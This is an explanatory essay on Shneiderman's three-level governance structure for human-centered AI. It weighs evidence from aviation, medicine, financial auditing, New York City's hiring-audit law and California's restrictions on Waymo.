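# Shneiderman's three-level governance structure for human-centered AI

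## What does Shneiderman propose, and why?

Ben Shneiderman is a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, where he became founding director of the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory in 1983. In October 2020 he published a three-level structure for governing artificial intelligence (AI). It consists of fifteen recommendations: five for the teams that write the software, five for the organizations that employ those teams, and five for the outside bodies that oversee an industry.

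The three-level structure is part of a larger program that Shneiderman calls human-centered AI, meaning AI that strengthens people's abilities and keeps them in control, even when machines do much of the work. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2022) describes technologies that "augment, amplify, empower, and enhance humans rather than replace them".

### Principles without instructions

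Companies and governments already had many principles for AI. SAP and Google published guidelines in 2018, the European Commission wrote its own for trustworthy AI, and China had the Beijing AI Principles. In his winter 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Shneiderman put the number of reports on responsible, fair or transparent AI at more than 400. He accepted principles such as "mitigate social biases" but argued that engineers cannot check their work against them. In his view, engineers need specific guidelines, clear examples and some criterion for knowing when they have done a good job.

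Others noticed the same gap. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared the guidelines to find overlaps and omissions, and examined how far people put them into practice. *Ethics of AI* (2021), a systematic literature review, cited studies in which practitioners had not adopted the guidelines and had few techniques for applying them.

Better instructions for engineers would solve only part of this problem. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) points out that most ethics tools for developers are designed as if the individual developer had the power to change the product, when employers, markets and governance structures often decide first. The best reason for having more than one level of governance is that an engineer who finds a biased model but has no say over the launch date needs somebody above the team to act.

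### From outside review to three levels

Shneiderman began with independent oversight, meaning review by a body that the developer does not control. In a November 2016 opinion piece for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he argued that faulty, biased or malicious algorithms call for it. Such a body can step in before launch, during use or after a failure. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, he compared review before launch to a zoning board reviewing the plans of a house and an inspector later issuing a certificate of occupancy. His slides for a 2017 talk, *Algorithmic Accountability* (Shneiderman, 2017), use the Federal Reserve as an example of continuous monitoring and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, as an example of analysis after a failure. In the slides he also lists what separates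 a strong overseer from a weak one: its degree of independence, its power to subpoena evidence, and its power to enforce its recommendations.

He wanted clearer liability too. Most software contracts hold the developer harmless, he told Science Friday, so nobody plainly answers for a failure.

Shneiderman has never quite settled which institution should do the overseeing. One candidate was a National Algorithms Safety Board modeled on the NTSB. In 2019, GeekWire reported, he accepted that it might be a "SWAT team" of algorithm experts who join other agencies' investigations. By 2021 he thought it more realistic for existing agencies to build their own capacity to investigate. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?*, Shneiderman (2023) presented the new board, the existing agencies, accounting firms and insurers to readers as open questions.

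Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, added the people inside the company in February 2020, when he traced three qualities of a good system to three groups of people. Engineers make it reliable through sound technical practice, managers make it safe by running an open safety culture, and independent bodies make it trustworthy by overseeing it. He chose "trustworthy" over "trusted" because people may trust a system that does not deserve it. He did little more than list the independent bodies in this paper, remarking that they "need much deeper discussions". In a companion paper with the same main title, Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, then presented the three levels as one of three new ideas. Shneiderman (2020), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ethics and Practice*, published the full version, with all fifteen recommendations, on October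 16, 2020, in the journal *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*.

### Automation and control together

Shneiderman's governance proposal rests on his argument that a good design can combine high automation with high human control. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank ranked automation on ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. On that scale, every step toward automation reduces human control. Shneiderman instead puts automation and control on separate axes. His fullest example is a device that gives pain medication to hospital patients. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. A machine that sets the dose from body sensors is more automated, but the sensors don't measure the patient's pain, and the patient has no say. A hand-held trigger gives the patient control, with a lockout of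 typically six to ten minutes to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman favors a design that keeps the trigger, uses sensors and machine learning to choose safe doses, and adds a control center where hospital staff monitor hundreds of these devices and review their records.

Shneiderman allows exceptions, such as airbags, which have to deploy before anyone can decide anything, and piano playing, where the pianist wants no automation. He also warns against too much human control and too much automation, citing the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of the latter.

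The examples make the claim plausible for devices with a user at the controls, but they only illustrate it, and Shneiderman lists objective measures of control and autonomy as future work. He also leaves open how operators stay alert and keep their skills when they seldom have to intervene. *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, a review of his 2022 book, notes that many AI developers instead favor systems that run reliably without human oversight. The claim matters for governance because, if people can stay in control of a highly automated system, it is fair to hold them responsible for what it does and worth keeping records that show who did what.

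### What teams and managers should do

A one-page list by Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, numbers the recommendations from 1 to 15, starting with the software team.

Engineers build audit trails (1), records of what a system and its operators did, along with tools to analyze them. These are modeled on aircraft flight recorders. Without a record, a failure stays unexplained and can happen again, and a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, leaves no trace. The trail also records who designed, coded, tested and revised the system, according to a profile of Shneiderman in Research Features. The team also adapts its workflow (2) to machine learning, in which a program picks up patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. This takes more effort to find out what users need and to collect, clean and label data.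 The team also uses charts to find gaps, errors and odd clusters in the data before a model learns from it.

Next comes testing (3), which includes verifying that a system meets its specification and validating that it does what its users need. Shneiderman wants many benchmark tasks and separate datasets for each context of use, since a model that works in one hospital may fail in another. Bias testing (4) checks whether a model that is accurate overall is unfair to women or to an ethnic minority. He wants outside stakeholders to take part in it because fairness toolkits are only a starting point. Designers are responsible for explainable user interfaces (5). An applicant whom a bank turns down for a mortgage should be able to see why and contest the decision, and the same display helps engineers find faulty data. He thinks it is even better to make the display so clear that users never need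 the explanation.

At the second level, managers aim to build a safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that lead an organization to look for hazards, report them and act on them. Executives often restate their commitment to safety (6) and back it up in hiring, training and the way they talk about failures, so that nobody treats a deadline as permission to skip tests. Recruiters write safety into job descriptions and bring in specialists from fields as different as forensics and ethnography. Managers also run exercises (7), because a team that has rehearsed a failure recovers faster from a real one. Staff and users report failures and near misses (8) through channels like those NASA runs for aviation and the Food and Drug Administration runs for medicines, so that small warnings reach someone who can act on them.

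An internal review board (9), like those in hospitals, meets every month to discuss those reports and future plans. It is meant to catch recurring mistakes and risky plans that the planners themselves approved. Last, the organization aligns itself with industry standards (10), which makes it less likely to mistake its own habits for good practice. It joins groups such as the IEEE, the engineering society, and measures itself against maturity models, which are graded descriptions of how well a company manages its software work.

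### Who could stop a release?

Shneiderman calls the third level "trustworthy certification by independent oversight". Certification is a formal statement by a reviewer that a product or organization meets a stated standard. In aviation, a regulator must certify an aircraft design before airlines may carry passengers in it. Shneiderman's five outside bodies differ greatly in how much power they have to enforce such a requirement.

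| Who acts | What they do | Failure they should catch | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies (11) | Set rules and investigate serious failures | Harm that a company finds cheaper to tolerate than to fix | Can block it where a law gives them that power |
| Accounting firms (12) | Audit AI projects and recommend changes | Claims that the company's own records do not support | Can withhold a favorable opinion |
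| Insurance companies (13) | Set conditions for cover and compensate for failures | Risks that the developer has underestimated | Can refuse cover, which blocks a release only where the law or the customers insist on insurance |
| Non-governmental and civil society organizations (14) | Test products, publish results, campaign | Harm to groups with little say in development | Can bring public pressure |
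| Professional organizations and research institutes (15) | Write voluntary standards and study failures | Bad practice that a whole industry shares | None |

Only government can forbid something and enforce the ban, and Shneiderman later moved it to a fourth level of its own. The other overseers can still have a lot of influence. His best example is the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that within two years got large companies to reduce gender and racial bias in their facial recognition products. He also says its pressure helped persuade leading companies to stop selling such products to the police in spring 2020, though the products were already on sale by then. Insurers have long required builders to follow codes for fire safety and structural strength, and Shneiderman would like to see a similar code for software.

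Accounting firms often have close relations with a client's internal audit committee, which Shneiderman sees as an advantage because the client is then more likely to follow their advice. But by the criteria he set out in 2017, that closeness also weakens the firms' independence, as do being paid by the client and lacking subpoena power. He and fellow researchers later proposed annual AI audits, which would partly address this problem. UMIACS's *How Can We Make AI Safe?*, a news item from a University of Maryland computing institute, explains that courts and government agencies could write the audits into law, as they have in finance. Auditors would then have the state's authority behind them when they refuse a client.

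### A hiring tool, level by level

Suppose an employer's software ranks job applicants and advances the highest-ranked to an interview. It advances 300 of 1,000 men (30 percent) and 210 of 1,000 women (21 percent), a ratio of 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies use to screen for discrimination, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The software would have needed to advance at least 240 women to meet that threshold. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because nine percentage points is more than four and a half times the standard error for groups of this size.

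The engineers check the audit trail, which records each applicant's data and score, the model version and what the recruiter did next. Suppose they find that the tool gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, and that more women than men have had one. Verification would have missed this, because the tool met its specification by preferring people who resemble past hires. Validation would have had a better chance of catching it, because the employer needs people who will do the job well, and nobody had checked whether career breaks are related to job performance. The team removes the feature, retrains the model and tests again for other inputs, such as dates of employment, that reveal a career break.

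The review board takes the decision away from people with a launch date to meet. It suspends the tool, has recruiters reopen the rejected applications, and asks why nobody ran the bias test earlier. If the gap was found in a trial, while recruiters were still making the choices themselves, the board records a near miss. If applicants have already lost interviews, the board treats it as a failure and must decide what to tell them.

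An outside auditor recomputes the ratio from the raw logs, runs the tool on applications that the team has never seen, and checks that recruiters did reopen the files. Suppose the repaired tool advances 246 women and still advances 300 men. The ratio is now 0.82, which meets the rule of thumb, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.95. A careful auditor would report that interval and ask for more data. If the employer ignores the report, the auditor can do nothing more, though a regulator or a court might be able to act.

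The case is plausible. Amazon scrapped an AI recruiting tool after it showed bias against women, and *Towards algorithm auditing* lists this among the reasons companies now worry about their algorithms.

### Objections, replies and admitted limits

Shneiderman raises several objections himself, including critics' claim that the team practices are luxuries most software teams cannot afford while innovation moves so fast. He replies that audit trails and testing take effort at the start but save money later by reducing injuries and damage. This argument works when the developer pays for the damage, but a vendor whose contract frees it from liability saves nothing by preventing a customer's loss. His reply therefore depends on the change in liability that he had been asking for since before he made the fifteen recommendations.

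Skeptics of the second level expect organizations' commitment to safety to be modest and fleeting, given short schedules and competition. Shneiderman concedes that organizations may need years to mature. In the meantime, he says, they can publish annual safety reports with standard measures and submit to independent oversight, which means the second level relies on the third to hold organizations to their commitments.

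Shneiderman uses historical examples to answer the fear that regulation will slow innovation. In Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that rules on car safety and fuel efficiency set off a wave of innovation, and that drug regulation was essential to the pharmaceutical industry's commercial success. These examples show that an industry can thrive under strict rules. Whether AI rules would have the same effect depends on how regulators write them, and he adds the condition that they do so carefully.

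His reply on professional bodies is the weakest. Industry experts often dominate these organizations and may push for looser standards. Shneiderman recommends diverse participation and open reporting, for instance through the public database of AI incidents that the Partnership on AI set up, but neither changes who pays for the work. In 2021 he counted OpenAI among the industry-supported research centers that could help with governance, and it is now one of the largest companies that such governance would have to cover.

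He acknowledges practical limits, according to Research Features. Engineers can test the parts of a system carefully, but a complete self-driving car, social media platform or electronic health record system is harder to check. It needs higher levels of oversight and reviews of its failures and near misses. These systems also depend on many suppliers for chips, training data, web services and maintenance, and what any of them supplies may change from one day to the next. In the hiring case, a supplier could update the component that reads résumés a week after the audit, and the auditor's opinion would then describe an earlier version of the tool.

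No industry is likely to adopt all fifteen recommendations at all three levels, so it matters a great deal which ones it leaves out. The hiring case could still work without the insurer or the standards group, but without the audit trail the board and the auditor would have had nothing to examine. Each recommendation also still needs research and testing to validate it, and Shneiderman expects wide adoption to take decades.

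## Do aviation, medicine and auditing support the proposal?

Aviation has the best record of the industries that Shneiderman borrows from. Worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. Arnold Barnett, the MIT professor who compiled the figures, credits better technology, extensive training and the work of regulators and crash investigators. His figures do not show how much each of these contributed, so each practice in the three-level structure needs its own evidence.

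### Flight recorders and independent investigators

Shneiderman's audit trail is modeled on the flight recorder, which grew out of the at first unexplained crashes of several de Havilland Comet jets in the early 1950s. According to Museums Victoria, David Warren, a fuel researcher in Melbourne, had seen a pocket-sized wire recorder and realized that a similar device could preserve cockpit speech and flight data. Investigators traced the Comet crashes to metal fatigue only after extensive ground tests.

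The invention did not spread on its merits alone. American authorities declined a demonstration, and Australia gave Warren little support until an airliner crashed at Mackay, Queensland, in 1960. The judge leading the inquiry urged that all airliners carry recorders. Australia then became the first country to require cockpit voice recording, according to its Defence Science and Technology Group.

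Competent people with no stake in the findings must also interpret the recorder's data. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for crash investigations in *Annex 13* (2024), which requires every country to have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator. The authority's only purpose is to prevent accidents, and it does not assign blame. The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative. The manufacturer's home country can therefore contribute expertise without controlling the inquiry.

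Many countries do not fully comply with these rules. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that only 63 percent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met the treaty's requirements. The share was 81 percent in the Commonwealth of Independent States and 19 percent in Africa. In March 2026 ICAO adopted new rules on conflicts of interest because some countries had ended investigations early or handed them to other organizations. The rules take effect in November 2028.

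Investigators can rarely compel anyone to act on what they find. In the United States, the NTSB issued 131 recommendations in 2025. Recipients have usually agreed to the board's recommendations. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* puts the rate between 80 and 83 percent from 1988 to 2008. But agreement can come slowly. A midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, and the board made 50 recommendations a year later. In July 2026 its chair, Jennifer Homendy, published a statement on those still open, insisting that all 50 were necessary.

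### NASA's reports of near misses

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects warnings before a crash, whereas investigators mostly use recorders after one. On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines. ASRS opened in April 1976 to provide one.

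Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can all file reports. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, waives fines and license suspensions for people who report their own violations. Under the conditions in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the violation must be inadvertent and involve no crime, accident or lack of competence, and the reporter must file within ten days and have no other violation on record in the past five years. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes (NASA, 2016).

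Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter. They remove everything that could identify the reporter, return the identifying strip of the form as proof of filing, and destroy the original. If a report describes a continuing hazard, they alert whoever can fix it, because NASA has no power to fix it. In 2023, after one such alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that marked pavement closed to aircraft.

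The FAA pays for most of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) but does not run it, because it expected pilots to distrust a system run by the agency that punishes them. NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* explains that NASA had no enforcement role and wanted the data for research. The same paper describes the weaknesses of schemes that airlines run themselves: fear of liability can distort an investigation, a company may suppress an embarrassing report, and its competitors may never learn the lesson. Shneiderman makes near-miss reporting a job for managers, but the NASA system he cites as a model is trusted in large part because it is independent of the airlines.

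ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million, and analysts have sent over 8,150 alerts. The reports helped shape the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

NASA calls the number of crashes this prevented "unknowable". People choose whether to report, so a rise in reports may mean more danger or more trust. NASA tried to measure how often such events happen by surveying aviation staff, but it curtailed the project in January 2007, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

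Trials elsewhere give only modest support. The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, describes a Swedish workplace study in which a near-miss scheme drew more suggestions from staff but did not significantly reduce accidents. After workers in a follow-up study were trained to recognize critical incidents, injuries became 56 percent less severe, but accidents were just as frequent.

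### Does safety culture explain the gap between airlines?

Reason's best-known evidence for safety culture is a comparison of airlines. He wrote that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident was one in 260,000 at the worst airlines and one in 11 million at the best, a factor of 42. Airlines fly much the same aircraft, with crews trained to similar standards, so Reason concluded that differences in safety culture probably account for most of the gap.

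Reason's figures came from a committee of the Flight Safety Foundation and reached him through an insurer and then a Swedish nuclear official. A more serious problem is that fatal accidents are so rare that chance can distort an airline's rate. An airline that makes 250,000 flights a year, with a true risk of one fatal accident per two million flights, would have one about every eight years. Its rate for the year of the accident would be one in 250,000, slightly worse than the worst in Reason's comparison.

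An airline's safety also depends on where it flies. In Barnett's data for 1987 to 1996, the risk of death on domestic jet flights was about 15 times as high in developing countries as in rich ones. But INFORMS's *Head to Head, No Proof Major Airlines Are Safer* (1999) reports that on routes between the two groups of countries, such as Paris to Karachi, airlines from developing countries did no worse than those from rich countries. If airline culture were the main cause of the gap, the gap should also have appeared on these shared routes. Airports, terrain, weather and air traffic control are more likely causes, although there were probably too few crashes on the shared routes to rule out a real difference between the airlines.

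Other comparisons are consistent with culture having some effect. *Airline Safety: Some Empirical Findings* found that the records of 18 US airlines differed by less than chance would predict, while those of 40 international carriers differed significantly. *Airline Safety: A Whole New World?* (Barnett, 2019) found that rich countries had similarly uniform records from 2008 to 2017, but that a wide gap separated them from the poorest countries. Wealth does not fully explain the differences, since the Flight Safety Foundation reports that between 2000 and 2007 several countries approaching rich-world living standards had safety records closer to those of the poorest.

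The evidence on outside audits is similarly hard to interpret. IATA reports that airlines on the register of its safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audit may make airlines safer, but safer airlines may also be more willing to sign up, and many unaudited airlines may fly in harder conditions.

### Medicine has more harm and fewer reports

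Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors review cases in which a patient died or was harmed. These conferences are the closest precedent for Shneiderman's internal review board. Most US states keep such reviews out of malpractice suits so that doctors can speak freely, but doctors often still hold back. In 2003 Pierluissi and colleagues published observations of 332 case presentations at four US teaching hospitals. Only 18 percent of those in internal medicine included an error that had harmed the patient, compared with 42 percent in surgery. There is little good evidence that the conferences reduce deaths.

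Researchers have measured the effects of another safety practice, the surgical checklist, much better. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. But Urbach and colleagues found no significant change in deaths after 101 Ontario hospitals adopted checklists. The Ontario result suggests that a practice may not work just because an organization has formally adopted it.

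The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of adverse events, meaning harm that follows the use of a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, while doctors and patients report voluntarily. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from several countries in 2006 and found that a median of 94 percent of adverse drug reactions went unreported. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' own reporting systems captured only 14 percent of the harm done to Medicare patients.

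When a harm is unusual, reports can reveal it even if only a small share of cases are reported. In 1999 US officials suspended a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of a rare bowel obstruction in infants, and the maker soon withdrew it. Heart attacks are so common that extra ones are easy to miss. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale for five years, until a clinical trial in 2004 found more heart attacks among patients who took it than among patients on a placebo.

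### The Boeing 737 MAX passed every check

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Shneiderman uses the crashes as an example of excessive automation, but they also test his governance proposal, because aviation already had working versions of all three levels.

The aircraft's large engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down, then did so again after the pilots corrected it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and react within seconds. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because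 Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the flight manual.

The FAA was poorly placed to catch this because it depended on Boeing for both staff and information. It had long delegated much of its certification work to Boeing employees, who approved designs on the agency's behalf. In its September 2020 report, the US House transportation committee described a 2016 internal survey in which 39 percent of the employees who responded perceived undue pressure. The committee also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the FAA.

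Near-miss reporting also failed. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's written report left out the most important symptoms and the remedy, so the mechanics did not understand the danger. After the crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

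The system worked much better after the second crash. Investigators recovered the recorders, regulators around the world grounded the fleet, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months. The redesigned software compares both sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. The MAX case supports Shneiderman's argument for recorders and for a regulator that can ground aircraft, but it also shows that all three levels can fail together when they rely on the same company's account of its product.

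### Auditors and insurers

Financial auditing has the same weakness in a plainer form, because the company under audit pays the auditor. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but those companies still pay them. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence behind 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. In an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, Duflo and colleagues tried to correct this incentive by assigning auditors to factories at random, paying them from a common pool and rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory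 as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution. Insurers have a better incentive, since they pay for the losses. In the nineteenth century New England's factory insurers inspected mills and pressed owners to install sprinklers. They could do so because fires were frequent enough for them to price the risk and it was clear which precautions worked.

### Conditions for success

A reporting system first needs legal protection for the people who report. The FAA puts its promise to pilots in writing, with exact limits, so a pilot can tell before filing a report whether it applies. Reason adds that reporting must be easy and that people need to see their reports lead to something. He also warns that punishing even one person over a report could stop reports from coming in.

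Cases also have to be similar for a lesson from one to apply to others. Thousands of aircraft share a design, so one crash can reveal a fault in all of them, and the same repair can fix it in each. Patients differ far more, so it is harder to tell whether the illness or the treatment caused a death, or to apply the lesson at another hospital.

Visible accidents matter for a similar reason. An airline cannot hide a crash, and the wreckage and recorders give investigators evidence to work from. Doctors may never notice that a drug caused a heart attack, and false accounts can look sound until the company runs out of money.

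Finally, someone has to be able to stop the product without the maker's consent, and be willing to do so. The NTSB can only make recommendations. The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, but it waited until March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the European Union had grounded the plane.

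## Who has used the structure, and has it been tested?

Researchers have mostly used Shneiderman's three levels to sort ideas about AI governance. Governments and companies have adopted some of the same practices, such as outside audits, mostly for their own reasons. Nobody appears to have tried all fifteen recommendations together and measured what changed. The evidence is about individual practices, and the two most informative cases are a New York City law on hiring software and California's dealings with the robotaxi company Waymo.

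### Sorting other people's ideas

Data61, a research group within CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has used the scheme most thoroughly. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) collected what software engineers call "patterns", or reusable solutions to common problems. They searched for material published up to July 2022 and kept 205 academic items and 69 from companies, governments and other practitioners. They counted each company as one item, so the 13 tools they found on Microsoft's website count once.

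They sorted the governance patterns by Shneiderman's levels, with industry patterns for regulators and other overseers, organization patterns for managers, and team patterns for developers. Each entry lists drawbacks as well as benefits, which is an improvement on a bare list of recommendations. For example, a regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product on a small scale under relaxed rules, but the product may then work badly on a large scale.

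By February 2023 the catalogue held 63 patterns, including 24 for governance, with eight at each level. It follows Shneiderman's levels more closely than his recommendations. Shneiderman makes building an audit trail the engineers' first duty, but the catalogue lists its nearest equivalent, an "ethical black box", as a product feature rather than as team governance.

In *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023), including one from the Australian bank Westpac, applied the catalogue to a chatbot. They listed the risks at each stage of its development, from planning to monitoring, and chose patterns to address them. Their recommendations for handling unethical answers after launch included a black box and independent oversight. The exercise suggests that developers can find something relevant in the catalogue at every stage, but it does not show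 that the patterns work.

Batool, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *Responsible AI Governance*, took the three levels from the catalogue and added national and international levels. They reviewed 61 studies of AI governance to see which ones explained who governs, what they govern, when in development they do it, and how. Only five covered all four, and one of those just said that "multiple parties" should be in charge. Twenty studies concentrated on how to govern and neglected the rest. Shneiderman starts with who must act, which fills a gap in the literature. But this review also came from Data61, and Zowghi had worked on the catalogue too, so the two papers are weak evidence that the scheme has spread widely.

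The number of levels can confuse readers. In his 2022 book, Shneiderman moved government regulation from the third level to a fourth level surrounding the other three. In the January 2026 survey *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu attributes all four levels to the 2020 work, then describes the same work as three "pillars" with fifteen recommendations. The three-level and four-level versions are one proposal and differ mainly in where they place government regulation.

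### Proposals for audits and insurance

Shneiderman himself has done much of the work of making the list more specific. In 2021 Falco, Shneiderman and 18 others, including a former NTSB chair and an employee of the reinsurer Swiss Re, published *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*. The plan limits audits to whether developers assess risks before launch, keep an audit trail during use, and follow the laws of each place and industry where the system runs. Auditors would work from rules with yes-or-no answers, drawn from existing laws, guidelines and good practice.

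The plan follows financial accounting, where the US Securities and Exchange Commission took less than 18 months to make public companies adopt common accounting principles in the 1970s. AI auditors had no such principles, and Falco and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet written minimum specifications for highly automated systems, and that robotics lacked both a standard black box and a procedure for investigating accidents. Financial trading systems, however, already recorded every trade because the business needed it, and requirements for recorders in self-driving cars were emerging from NTSB guidance.

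Insurers would be among the enforcers, but they need to know who caused a loss before they can price it. Suppose a garage repairs a flat tire on a self-driving car, the repair throws off the sensors, and the car crashes. The insurer has to divide the blame among the garage, the manufacturer and the operator, and without a detailed record it can only guess. The University of Maryland's *Making AI safe with independent audits* explains that insurers could charge less for cars with a documented history of safe driving. In 2023 Shneiderman noted that Underwriters Laboratories, a product-safety group, was setting up a Digital Safety Research Institute to study how to make algorithmic systems safer.

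In February 2023, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2023) released a policy brief on safer algorithmic systems whose three recommendations closely follow Shneiderman's three levels. Medsker (2023), in *AI Policy Matters*, lists him as the brief's lead author. The brief calls for research on development methods, testing and audit trails, for safety cultures led by management, and for internal and independent oversight. According to VentureBeat, it also suggests two methods from cybersecurity: "red team" tests, in which experts try to break a system, and rewards for users who report serious flaws. Medsker notes that ACM writes such briefs to inform policymakers, not to advocate particular policies. The brief brought Shneiderman's proposal to a wider audience but did not commit any company to follow it.

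### New York City's audit law

New York was the first city to require independent audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies when software "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's judgment in hiring or promotion. Every year the employer must hire an independent auditor to compare how often the software selects people of each sex and race, and post a summary online. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the software.

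For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5 percent) and notices from 13 (about 3 percent). Some of the other employers may not use such software. Others may have decided that their recruiters give more weight to something else, which takes the software outside the law's definition. So if two employers use the same model, it is possible that only one needs an audit. The students could not look inside the companies, so they could not tell whether an employer with no audit on its website had broken the law. The paper's title refers to this situation.

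Nearly all the posted audits showed ratios above 0.8, the usual warning line. Employers with worse results have a good reason not to post them. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and publishing an audit gives no protection against one. Pilots have the opposite incentive under NASA's reporting system, because filing a report gives them some protection from punishment.

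The law also sets no minimum ratio. The employer in the earlier hiring example could have published its ratio of 0.70 and kept using the tool, at least until someone brought a case under federal discrimination law. Its auditor might never have found the problem with career breaks, because most employers lease their software from a vendor, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the model's workings or training data.

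Enforcement was poor as well. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, summarizes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 line about hiring software, 75 percent of their test calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

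Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the tools altogether because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. It is hard to say whether applicants benefited, because employers do not have to publish how biased their human recruiters are. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

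This is stronger evidence against how New York wrote and enforced its law than against independent audits in general. Employers decide whether the law covers them, they choose and pay the auditor, and they don't have to change anything after a bad result. The Gujarat pollution experiment changed how auditors were chosen and paid, and the audit reports became more accurate and the factories polluted less.

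### Waymo and the premise of human control

California regulators have a much stronger tool, because Waymo needs a permit to run cars with nobody in the driver's seat. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

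Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, which makes them near misses. California stopped the cars before anyone was hurt, whereas the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a fatal crash.

Similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and a nationwide pause. In June, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars because their software might take them into closed freeway construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Freeway rides gradually resumed from late July, but cars kept entering construction zones. Days after the November ban, Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, because the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police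 signaled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A regulator's power to stop a product is less useful if the regulator cannot tell whether a repair has worked before the product returns.

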